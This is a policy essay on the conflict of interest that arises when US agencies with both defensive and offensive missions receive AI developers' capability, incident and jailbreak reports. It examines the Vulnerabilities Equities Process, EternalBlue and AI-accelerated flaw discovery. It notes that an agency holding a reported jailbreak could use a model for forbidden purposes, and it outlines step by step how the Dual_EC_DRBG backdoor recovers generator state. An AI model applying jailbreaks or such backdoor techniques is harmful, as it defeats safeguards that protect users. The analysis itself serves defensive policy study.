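# Conflict of interest when security agencies receive AI incident reports and also pursue offensive AI

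## Why one report can serve both defence and attack

Companies that build advanced AI models sometimes discover that a model can do something dangerous, such as break into computers or weaken the encryption that protects data, and they increasingly report this to a government. In the United States and some other countries, much of the government's expertise on such dangers is in a dual-mission agency, which is responsible for both protecting systems and spying on or attacking those of others. Such an agency can use a company's report for mitigation, which means removing or reducing the danger, for example by patching systems, issuing warnings or adding safeguards. It can also use the report for exploitation, which means gaining or keeping a way to spy or attack.

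Defensive and offensive uses are hard to separate because both start with the same technical work, such as finding flaws in software. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't know about and for which no patch exists. A model that can find zero-days for an attack on power stations can also find them for the people who repair power stations. Based on this point and interviews with 66 experts, the paper proposes an early warning system for the United States. Developers and outside testers would report dangerous abilities to a coordinating office, which would pass the serious reports on to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to act on them.

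### Four things a developer may report

What a recipient can do with a report depends a good deal on what kind of report it is.

An incident report is an account, given to an authority, of harm or a near miss involving an AI system. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed a broad version of incident reporting. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a structured argument that it poses no threat to national security. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if no one was harmed. The developer would have 24 hours to notify a government agency, which could then question the model extensively and examine some of its internal workings to find the cause. A recipient that wanted to mount an attack would learn a method that had worked, or nearly worked, in the real world,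 and under Ortega's scheme it would also get access to the model.

A capability report tells an authority about a dangerous thing an AI model can do, whether or not harm has followed. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo that condenses the early warning proposal for Congress, distinguishes capability reports from incident reports by timing, because capability reports are meant to prevent the worst incidents before they happen. The recipient learns, at a minimum, that something is possible. An agency that knows a model can break into a class of device can decide whether to pay for such a model without having to guess whether it would work. What else the recipient learns depends on what the developer includes. O'Brien and colleagues would include all the tests of dangerous abilities with their results, the planned safeguards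 and the computing power used in training. They would leave out the model's design, training data and training techniques, which a thief could use to build a competing system. Their list protects the developer's trade secrets fairly well, but it gives less protection to the owners of whatever the model broke into during the tests, because the results may include a working attack.

Developers also learn of jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to do what its developer has set it to refuse. A Senate bill of July 2026, in a text from Senator Warner's office (2026), lists such attacks with poisoned training data and model theft as ways of exploiting a weakness in the AI system itself. An agency that receives a report of a jailbreak gains a method that works until the developer fixes the weakness. If the model is already on public sale, an agency that kept the jailbreak secret could use the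 model for purposes the developer forbids. The line between a jailbreak and a capability is blurry, as O'Brien and colleagues concede, because a tester may need a jailbreak to reach a capability.

The last kind of report concerns a software flaw that the model found in somebody else's product. The recipient learns about the flaw and can use it right away if the report includes attack code. The encryption weaknesses that AI found in 2026 are an example. A government that learns of such a flaw must decide whether to disclose it so that the maker can fix it or keep it secret for its own use. This is called an equities decision, and the United States has a procedure for it, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP).

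### The American agencies

Four US bodies recur in what follows.

The National Security Agency (NSA) has two core missions, its future director told senators before his confirmation (Rudd, in *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd, USA*). One is signals intelligence, the collection of foreign communications and data. The other is cybersecurity for the government's national security systems and for defence contractors. The NSA also "enables computer network operations", according to its web page *Mission & Combat Support*.

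US Cyber Command defends the Pentagon's networks and supports offensive and defensive operations by the rest of the armed forces. It carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026).

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, leads the defence of civilian federal networks and coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure such as power and water. Rudd's description of CISA's duties to the senators included no spying or attacking.

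The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department's civilian unit for testing AI models and the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 pre-release model evaluations and was the industry's main point of contact in government, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

General Joshua Rudd runs both the NSA and Cyber Command. He told the Senate that this arrangement lets him make decisions "at the speed of war" (Rudd, 2026, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd, USA*). The NSA's internal divisions may change, however. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* that the agency plans to create five mission centres, with work due to begin in October.

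The military side wants advanced AI. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that the department must use AI "across the range of cyber operations" and that a purely defensive posture was no longer enough (Sutton (2026), in *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*). Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*, found in budget documents that Cyber Command's request for an effort named "AI for Cyber Operations" rose from $5 million in fiscal 2026 to $138 million in fiscal 2027. The budget request is weaker evidence of offensive interest than Sutton's testimony, because the passage Matishak quotes is about spotting malicious activity and responding to threats faster. Both sources show that the military is interested in advanced AI, but neither shows anyone turning a developer's report into an attack.

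### What counts as a conflict of interest

A conflict of interest exists when a person or body has a duty to exercise judgement for one purpose and also has an interest that could sway that judgement. A clerk who must forward every report unopened has no conflict, whatever the clerk prefers, because the job involves no judgement. A conflict can exist without misconduct. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict as soon as the company's case comes before the judge, even if the judge would have ruled fairly. Courts still expect the judge to step aside, because nobody else can check the judge's motives.

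An agency that accepts a report so that somebody can fix the danger takes on a duty to help get it fixed. If the agency would gain an intelligence source by leaving the danger in place, it also has an interest that conflicts with that duty.

Agencies that receive incident reports and also spy on hostile states face a trade-off between two legitimate aims, but they also have a conflict of interest. Patching a flaw protects the people who use the product, while keeping it secret may let spies learn what a hostile army is planning. A government would have to weigh these aims even if its spies and its defenders worked in entirely separate organisations. A defender of the agencies could argue that this ordinary trade-off is the only problem, because spying on hostile states is a lawful public task and not a private interest like a judge's shareholding. However, if an official with no stake in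 either mission made the decision, the trade-off would be just as hard but there would be no conflict of interest. O'Brien and colleagues wanted something close to this for their coordinating office, which was to be "not beholden" to any particular party, with funding and staff arranged to keep it so. For cyber reports they suggested CISA as the lead defender, alongside offices of the energy and Treasury departments, and their tentative list for that group includes neither the NSA nor Cyber Command.

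Any particular case therefore depends on who decides and on the terms under which the agency received the report. The terms may include a purpose limit, which restricts what a recipient may do with reported information. O'Brien and colleagues sketched agreements under which agencies would promise, as far as the law allowed, to use a report only as specified.

Not every double use of information creates a conflict. Cyber Command runs a voluntary information exchange with more than a hundred companies, and Rudd said openly that such sharing helps the companies defend themselves and helps the command act against the hackers who attack them. These two uses are compatible because a company loses nothing when the command goes after its attacker. Exploiting a flaw in the company's own product does create a conflict, because the flaw stays useful only while the company's customers stay exposed.

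A second conflict arises when the recipient is also the developer's customer. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted access to all the AI models, while it was taking a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Bennet (2026), in *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency’s Push for Access*, described the talks with developers as a way to evaluate models and also to speed up the agency's purchases of them. An agency evaluating a model ought to treat its ability to break into networks as a hazard, but if the agency is also a buyer, it may want the model for that ability, and may want it early and with fewer restrictions. The developer's judgement is under pressure too, because reporting a dangerous ability to an agency that wants to buy it also promotes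 the model.

This conflict depends on whether the agency buys from the developer, not on whether it has an offensive mission.

### An invented example: the router

Suppose a laboratory is testing an unreleased model. The testers give the model the built-in software of a router used in millions of homes, clinics and small offices. In most attempts, the model writes a working attack that uses a zero-day in the login page to give an outsider control of the router. The laboratory sends the government a capability report and attaches one of the attacks as proof. The report discloses a usable flaw and the model's ability to produce such attacks. If the testers describe their set-up, it also discloses a method for getting more of them.

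A defensive analyst first tests the attack on a router to rule out a false alarm. The analyst then works out which software versions have the flaw and how many of the routers can be reached from the internet, and calls the manufacturer. The agency holds its public warning until the manufacturer has a patch ready, so that criminals don't get a head start. Meanwhile, the laboratory delays the model's release or adds safeguards, and runs the model against other routers to find similar flaws.

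O'Brien and colleagues imagined a similar case on a larger scale. CISA confirms the developer's finding and alerts the National Security Council, and federal agencies then use the model to find flaws across critical infrastructure so they can be patched. A year later a hostile state builds an equally capable model and attacks, to little effect. Everyone who handles the report in this scenario is a defender, but the customer's conflict could still arise, because in the shorter version that FAS published, CISA responds by giving the developer a contract.

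An attacker's analyst begins with the same bench test and draws up the same list of versions, but then wants to know which foreign ministries and arms factories use the router, and whether the attack can run without leaving traces. This analyst must not call the manufacturer, because a patch would end the flaw's usefulness wherever people installed it. The analyst would also like to have the model, because a model that finds flaws can supply another when this one is patched.

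O'Brien and colleagues wrote that defenders have time to prepare only while hostile parties either do not know of a new ability or cannot access a model that has it. They were writing about outside enemies, but a dual-mission agency learns of the ability from the report and may get access to the model through a testing agreement or a purchase.

The agency could also protect only itself, by instructing the staff of its own networks to replace that router or switch off its remote login, without giving a reason, and telling nobody else. Its own systems would then be safe, but the flaw would still work abroad and in the homes and clinics. An official could defend this as success on both missions, because the NSA describes its cybersecurity work as protecting national security systems, with an initial focus on defence contractors, and a clinic's router falls into neither category. But the same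 web page promises security advisories to anyone who needs them, so the agency does not see its duty as limited to its own networks. Silence also puts the agency's own interests at risk, because contractors' employees take work home to ordinary routers, and if one laboratory's model can find the flaw, a model in another country will probably find it too.

From outside, these outcomes look alike for weeks or months. If a patch appears, the laboratory knows that somebody contacted the manufacturer. If none appears, the manufacturer may be slow, the agency may be overworked, or the agency may have decided to keep the flaw, and the laboratory cannot tell which. Published test results would give outsiders a little more information, but the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office discusses reports that someone had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings.

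The laboratory can protect the router's owners by reporting the flaw directly to the manufacturer on the same day that it writes to the government. A patch can fix the flaw, but it cannot remove the model's ability to write attacks on routers, which the agency still knows about from the report.

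## The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process and the EternalBlue leak

If the agency in the router example wanted to keep the flaw for spying, US policy would require it to put the decision to other agencies first. The government set up this procedure, the VEP, in 2010 and kept it classified until 2014. That year, researchers found Heartbleed, a flaw in software that websites use to encrypt traffic, and Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years. According to Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the spy agencies, denied this and supported its denial by revealing the VEP, which it described as "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities".

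In its first years the process was mostly not followed. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zetter that only the NSA was reviewing flaws between 2010 and 2013, and that it did so internally, without bringing them to the National Security Council.

The White House published a revised charter for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process on 15 November 2017, along with a statement that Lawfare reproduced (Sauter, *Document*, 2017). Pressure for more openness had grown after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked a collection of NSA attack tools, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017). The Washington Times (2017) noted that attackers had by then used lost government tools on a large scale.

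### How the board decides

Under the 2017 charter, a flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. A flaw counts as publicly known if the product's maker is aware of it. Bad settings don't count as flaws, and neither do products designed without any security. An agency that learns of a qualifying flaw sends the secretariat a description, a list of the affected products and a recommendation to disclose the flaw or keep it secret.

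The NSA is the secretariat. When an agency submits a flaw, the NSA has one business day to notify the other agencies, which then have five business days to agree or object. An agency that objects discusses the flaw with the agency that submitted it, and if they can't settle the matter within seven business days, the case goes to the Equities Review Board.

The board meets monthly and has members from ten departments and agencies: the Office of Management and Budget, ODNI, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The Defense Department's members include the NSA and Cyber Command, and the Justice Department's include the FBI, which uses hacking tools to gather evidence. A National Security Council official directs the process.

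The charter has four groups of criteria. The first, on defense, covers how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. The second covers the flaw's value for intelligence, military operations and law enforcement, and whether the agencies have another way to get the same information. The third covers the damage to relations with industry if companies learned that the government had known about the flaw, and the fourth covers the effect on relations with foreign governments. The charter gives no weights or formula. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zetter that even Microsoft struggles to judge how risky a flaw is, because it can't trace every cash machine or medical device that contains its code.

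If the board can't agree, it votes. An agency that loses the vote can contest the result, and the dispute moves up through the National Security Council. If the flaw is to be disclosed, the agency that submitted it normally has seven business days to tell the maker. If the flaw is kept secret, the board reviews it again each year, or sooner if someone else starts exploiting it. The board can also choose something in between, such as limiting how agencies use the flaw or advising selected organisations on how to protect themselves.

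The NSA's job as secretariat matters because the agency also finds flaws, recommends what to do with them and takes part in the board's discussions. It therefore keeps the files on decisions in which it has a large stake.

Nondisclosure agreements are the most important exception. According to Zetter, flaws that an agency buys under such an agreement are exempt from review, as are flaws that a foreign government shares under a memorandum of understanding. Agencies must still tell the board's chair about these flaws and tell the other members how many they have excluded. The public text of the 2017 charter states only that agreements with private or foreign partners could restrict the government's options for disclosure, which leaves open whether the board reviews such flaws at all. Sellers usually ask for a nondisclosure agreement so that they can sell the same flaw to other customers. The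 exception therefore covers some of the flaws that several parties are most likely to have already.

The VEP is a policy that any administration can change, except for the duty to report to Congress, which is set by law. Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who has worked on cybersecurity in the White House, told Zetter that he could easily imagine the default changing from disclosing flaws to keeping them secret.

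### What the government has disclosed

The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that had gone through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. It had kept the others secret for national security reasons, or the makers had fixed them before the NSA notified them.

The NSA gave no totals, so the remaining 9% could have been a handful of flaws or hundreds. The figure includes flaws the agency disclosed only after using them, no matter how long it used them. Joseph Menn of Reuters, citing current and former officials, reported at the time that the NSA often exploited flaws before disclosing them. The percentage also gives every flaw equal weight, although an agency has the most reason to keep the most powerful ones.

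In 2016, Healey estimated from public evidence that the government kept a single-digit number of new flaws each year and held dozens in total, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands many people had assumed.

The first official count came out in early 2025, when Senator Ron Wyden published the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. In fiscal 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws through the VEP. Of these, 29 were new, and the other 10 were flaws the board had reviewed in earlier years and kept secret. If the 29 made up 91% of the new flaws reviewed that year, the board would have kept about three. That is consistent with Healey's estimate, but the calculation assumes that an old NSA percentage still applied to the whole government, and it leaves out any flaws that were exempt from review.

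The one-page appendix does not give the number of flaws the board kept, or how long it had held the ten. Intelligence agencies also don't collect information on how many of the 39 the makers patched, a serious gap in a process whose main aim is to get flaws fixed. An aide to Wyden told Zetter that the public also does not know how often "offensive agencies" outvote defensive ones, which is the most useful figure for judging the conflict of interest. The law requires a public appendix every year, but no later one appears to be public as of December 2026.

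### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. It let an outsider take control of a computer without the user clicking on anything. Most public information about the NSA's use of it comes from former officials, mostly unnamed, who spoke to Ellen Nakashima and Craig Timberg of the *Washington Post* in May 2017.

By their account, the NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years. One former official compared it to "fishing with dynamite" because it brought in so much intelligence. Officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to tell Microsoft about, and decided to keep it. If the account is right, the NSA started using EternalBlue by early 2012, when, as Daniel told Zetter, flaws were not reaching the National Security Council. The NSA alone therefore probably made the first decision to keep it. Whether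 the board looked at EternalBlue later is unknown.

The Shadow Brokers started publishing NSA tools in August 2016. According to the *Post*, the NSA warned Microsoft after learning that EternalBlue was among the stolen tools. Microsoft cancelled its February 2017 round of updates and released a patch on 14 March. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later, on 14 April.

WannaCry, a self-spreading program that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom, began its attack on 12 May. It used EternalBlue to move between computers and reached more than 200,000 of them in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least a third of hospital trusts, and the health department later estimated that it cost the health service £92 million. The US government blamed North Korea for the attack.

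NotPetya followed on 27 June. According to the US and British governments, the Russian military planted it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread through the networks of multinational companies and destroyed their data. The shipping company Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million, and the drug maker Merck lost about $870 million. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion, as Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired*.

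EternalBlue caused only part of this damage. NotPetya also stole passwords from the computers it infected and used them to get into patched computers. WannaCry's victims had two months to install the patch, though Microsoft did not release a public patch for some older versions of Windows until after the attack began. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, most users would have had years instead of weeks to install the patch.

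The NSA's warning gave users some protection and probably prevented much worse damage. But the agency had already lost control of the tool by then, so it had little to gain from staying quiet. The warning is therefore weak evidence of how the agency chooses between defence and spying while a flaw is still secret.

A government can also reveal a flaw to others by using it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group that others have linked to China was using a version of NSA tools by March 2016, more than a year before the April 2017 leak. One of the flaws involved was closely related to the one EternalBlue exploited. Symantec thought the group might have copied the attack after observing it in network traffic.

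### The odds that somebody else finds the flaw

A third way to lose a flaw is rediscovery, when somebody else finds it independently. Suppose that each year there is a probability r that somebody else finds a given flaw. The probability that nobody has found it after one year is 1 − r, and after t years it is (1 − r)^t. The probability that somebody has found it is therefore:

1 − (1 − r)^t

Two studies from 2017 estimated r. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private supplier and found that others discovered about 5.7% of the flaws per year and that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris looked at duplicate bug reports for web browsers, Android phones and other widely used software, and found that a second party discovered 15% to 20% of flaws within a year.

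The table applies the formula to these rates, using 15% for Herr and his co-authors, and to two higher rates that are only illustrations.

| Yearly rate r | Chance of rediscovery after 6.9 years | Time until the chance reaches one half |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 33% | 11.8 years |
| 15% (Herr, Schneier and Morris) | 67% | 4.3 years |
| 30% (illustration) | 91% | 1.9 years |
| 50% (illustration) | 99% | 1 year |

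An agency that keeps a flaw for 6.9 years has a two-in-three chance of remaining its only finder at RAND's rediscovery rate, but a one-in-three chance at the rate from Herr and his colleagues. Whether long retention looks reasonable therefore depends largely on which study is used.

The two studies measured different things. RAND could count a rediscovery only when it became public, so it missed cases where another spy agency found the same flaw and kept quiet. The true rate is probably higher than 5.7%. Herr and his co-authors studied products that many people were searching for bugs, but an agency may prefer to keep flaws in products that few others search. Their rate may therefore overstate how often others rediscover the flaws a government holds.

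The formula also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose half of the flaws have a 30% chance of being rediscovered each year and nobody ever rediscovers the other half. The average rate in the first year is still 15%, but the chance of rediscovery within 6.9 years is 46% rather than the 67% the formula gives.

The risk of theft weakens the case for keeping a vulnerability secret. Adding a hypothetical 2% yearly chance that someone steals the tool to RAND's rediscovery rate raises the chance of losing exclusive control within 6.9 years from 33% to 42%. EternalBlue shows that this risk is real, but one case isn't enough to estimate its size.

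### Mythos and the speed of discovery

Both studies are from a time when finding a serious flaw usually took a skilled person days or weeks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws, and gave about 50 organisations early access so they could repair their software. They found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within two months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

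Anthropic also ran the model on open-source software. The model flagged 23,019 suspected flaws and, by its own estimate, 6,202 of them were high or critical, according to the company's May update, excerpted in *Project Glasswing* (skybrian, 2026). By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of those flaws, according to figures relayed to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Anthropic had disclosed about forty times as many flaws as the US government did through the VEP in all of fiscal 2023.

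The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of how few patches there were. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic said that people could not check, report and fix flaws as fast as the model found them. Microsoft's experience supports this. A ProPublica article by Renee Dudley and Doris Burke, republished by Techdirt, described an internal slide showing that Mythos had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint software in April alone. A manager told colleagues they were in "a mad dash" to catch up.

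Figures from sources other than Anthropic also show the increase. TechSpot (2026) reported that the number of flaws fixed in each release of Linux rose from about 500 to nearly 2,000. Some of the new discoveries came from GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that helped find more than 1,000 critical flaws in Linux and other open-source projects. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) noted that publicly disclosed flaws of all kinds passed 100,000 for the year on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably speeding up both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws.

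Duplicate reports are better evidence of a higher r than a rise in discoveries, since people could all be finding different flaws. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle Linux security reports, wrote in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that the team had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day. Most were now correct, and every day the team saw two people report the same bug, which had "never happened before". *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026) quotes a message from Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat, who also said that separate groups using AI were finding the same flaw during the embargo, the period when finders keep a flaw secret so that the maker can fix it. This period is usually 90 days or less, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

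One bug hunter in the same mailing-list discussion, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), disagreed, having sent about a dozen flaws to a large project without hearing of any duplicates. That is a small sample, and Tarreau sees far more reports. But neither Tarreau nor Lang gave a yearly rate, and both were describing popular software that many people scan with similar tools. There is good evidence that r has risen for such software, but how much it has risen for the flaws that governments keep is unknown.

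Even so, the direction matters a lot for the VEP. Suppose an agency has held a flaw for six years at RAND's rate and the rate then jumps to 50% for one year. The chance that someone else has found the flaw by the end of the seventh year is 65%, compared with 34% if the rate had stayed the same. At a yearly rate of 50%, keeping a flaw for one month is about as risky as keeping it for a year at RAND's rate, so the charter's annual review would be much too slow.

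The volume of flaws is also a problem. A board that meets monthly can carefully discuss a few contested flaws, but if agencies submitted them at the rate Anthropic does, it would have to rely on the submitting agency's recommendation for nearly all of them. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the coming surge in flaws requires changes to how the government decides which ones to keep secret. In an article whose abstract appears in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026), former White House adviser Melissa Hathaway sees a growing tension between offence and defence and calls for governments and companies to coordinate disclosure and repair.

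### The case for keeping some flaws

Rob Joyce, the White House official who oversaw the 2017 charter and had earlier run the NSA's hacking unit, defended keeping some flaws secret. He argued that they let the government pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). The former officials' description of EternalBlue suggests that the intelligence can be very valuable, although the public can't check this. Disclosing a flaw also doesn't make other countries disclose theirs. But Healey and Daniel write that NSA hackers themselves wanted to tell the makers about some of the most dangerous flaws.

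Disclosure can also put users at risk. Once a patch is out, attackers can study it to find the flaw and attack users who have not installed it. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) reports that attacks now follow disclosure within about three hours, while organisations take 243 days on average to install a patch. It also cites a test in which Mythos produced eight different exploits from known flaws for less than $20,000. When nobody else is likely to find a flaw, keeping it secret may make users safer for a while.

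This argument depends on r being low. If a criminal finds a flaw that the government has kept secret, users have no patch to install, which is worse than having one that many people install late. So the case for retention is strongest when the flaw is obscure, few Americans use the product, and an agency needs the flaw for a particular operation and will disclose it soon afterwards. It is weakest for a flaw like EternalBlue, which affected most of the world's office computers and which the NSA kept for years.

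AI may also reduce what agencies gain from keeping software flaws secret. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, reports the cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that companies could use AI to find and fix so many bugs that governments run short of ones to exploit. An agency facing a shortage might be less willing to disclose the flaws it has. But *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the think tank IAPS, points out that a state with enough computing power could have AI find new flaws in a target's software whenever it needed them. Such a state would lose little by disclosing any one flaw, but would want to keep its access to a capable model.

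### Whether the VEP covers AI capability reports

The VEP is of little help here because it deals with flaws. The login page flaw in the router example fits the charter well. If the manufacturer does not know about the flaw, an agency that wants to keep it secret should submit it for review. If the laboratory has already told the manufacturer, the flaw counts as publicly known and the board has nothing to decide.

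The model's ability to write attacks is much harder to fit into the charter, which defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system that someone could exploit. Writing good attack code is not a weakness of that kind. A jailbreak might qualify, because it defeats the model's safeguards, but the developer who reports one already knows about it, so it too would count as publicly known.

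Even if the board agreed to consider a capability, its usual choice of whether to disclose would make little sense, because disclosure under the VEP means telling the maker, and the model's maker sent the report. Patching the router would not remove the model's capability either. Useful responses would include delaying the model's release, restricting who can use it, and giving defenders access first. The board cannot order any of these, though it could pass on advice about protection.

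Some of the charter's criteria would still be useful, especially the likelihood that others will find the same thing, which for a capability means that another developer builds an equally good model. IAPS estimated in spring 2026 that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones and could match Mythos by November or sooner. A capability would then stay secret for much less time than the 6.9 years that RAND found for exploits. An agency that stayed silent about a capability would gain a few months' advantage at most, and the people who needed to prepare would have that much less time to do so.

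Confidentiality could weaken the process even for ordinary flaws. A developer that shares test results or gives an agency access to an unreleased model will usually want a nondisclosure agreement to protect its trade secrets, and the US order of June 2026 on frontier models has its own nondisclosure terms. If an agreement covers the flaws in a report, the agency could argue that it is not free to disclose them. An agreement that covers everything the model produces could also restrict disclosure of flaws that the agency's own staff find with the model, even though these look more like ordinary government discoveries.

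The public figures leave out exempt flaws, so it is not known whether any agency has used the exception this way. Developers could reduce the risk by stating in each agreement that it does not prevent anyone from telling a manufacturer about a flaw. This would keep the flaws subject to the VEP, but it would not limit what the agency does with the model.

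## Dual_EC_DRBG: the NSA's influence on an encryption standard

The VEP deals with flaws that an agency discovers, but an agency that advises others on security can also introduce flaws itself. There is strong but incomplete evidence that the NSA did this with Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that became part of a US encryption standard in 2006.

The standard came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian Commerce Department agency that now also houses CAISI. NIST writes encryption standards for federal agencies outside national security, but companies around the world use them too. Kostyuk and Landau (2022) point out in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* that these include companies in countries that don't necessarily trust the United States. Federal law required NIST to consult the NSA, which had far more expertise in encryption, but weak encryption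 makes the NSA's spying easier.

### What a random number generator does

Encryption software needs secret numbers, called keys, that nobody can guess. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) explains that a computer collects a small amount of physical randomness and then uses an algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator to stretch it into as many numbers as the software needs. The generator keeps an internal number called its state. Each time the software requests a random number, the generator calculates a new state from the old one, then calculates an output from the new state.

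Anyone who learns the state can do the same calculations and predict every later output. The software sends some outputs over the internet unencrypted, for example to label a new connection, and uses others as secret keys, so a safe generator must make it infeasible to calculate the state from a public output.

### The two points and the secret number

Dual_EC_DRBG does its calculations on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding s copies of a point P gives the multiple sP. A computer can calculate sP quickly even when s has 78 digits. The generator's security depends on the assumption that nobody can find s from P and sP.

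The standard specified two points, P and Q. If the current state is s₁, the generator calculates its output r₁ and its next state s₂ as follows, where x(…) means the horizontal coordinate of a point:

r₁ = x(s₁Q)

s₂ = x(s₁P)

In the basic version, r₁ is 256 bits long. The generator drops the first 16 bits and releases the other 240.

For any such P and Q there is a number d for which P = dQ. Finding d from the two points should be infeasible, but whoever made the points could have chosen d first and calculated one point from the other. An attacker who knows d and sees one full output can then find the next state:

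1. The attacker tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. About half of them match a point on the curve, and one of those points is s₁Q (or its mirror image, which works equally well).
2. The attacker multiplies the point by d. Since dQ = P, the result is d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P.
3. The horizontal coordinate of s₁P is s₂, the generator's next state.

The attacker can identify the right candidate by checking against a little more output. The attacker never needs to find s₁, which was supposed to be infeasible.

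Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft tested this by making their own Q from a number they chose. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state, according to their slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. In 2014 a larger team, including Bernstein and colleagues, put its own points into real encryption software and attacked the kind of encrypted connection that websites use. Against one version of BSAFE, a software toolkit from the security company RSA, 16 processors recovered the state in under three seconds. Most of the other attacks took one to three hours.

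### How the generator got into the standard

The NSA supplied Dual_EC_DRBG to an industry standards committee that included NIST. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked another participant, Don Johnson, where the constant Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for a random private key. He wrote that Q could also be generated in a way that left no private key for anyone to keep, but that "NSA kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey said ten years later that he had not understood at the time why this was significant.

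By 2005, participants had worked out that whoever generated the points could have a back door. The NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted devices already using them to qualify for federal certification. NIST added an appendix explaining how users could generate their own points but recommended against it, and products that used other points could not be certified.

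In March 2006 the academic cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen showed a separate problem, a measurable bias in the outputs, and two Dutch researchers improved on his result in May. The obvious fix was to release far fewer bits at each step, which would also have closed the back door because an attacker would have had too many missing bits to guess. The NSA told NIST that the fix wasn't needed. NIST accepted this and published the standard in June.

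The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had already adopted the generator in 2005. Nineteen of the 24 countries that voted had approved ISO's own draft, which did not include Dual_EC_DRBG, but the US delegation objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement.

Shumow and Ferguson presented their attack at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door. In November, Schneier wrote in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor". NIST wrote to him that it would keep the algorithm because it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers.

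Most cryptographers assumed that nobody would use the generator after that. But NIST issued 73 certificates for products containing it between July 2008 and March 2014, according to the cr.yp.to blog (2014). Schneier told Scientific American that companies included it mainly to be eligible for government contracts.

### The 2013 disclosures and the payment to RSA

In September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica published stories based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Ball, Borger and colleagues reported that the NSA was spending more than $250 million a year on a programme to make commercial technology "exploitable", and that one of its goals was to influence encryption standards. Internal memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness the Microsoft researchers had found.

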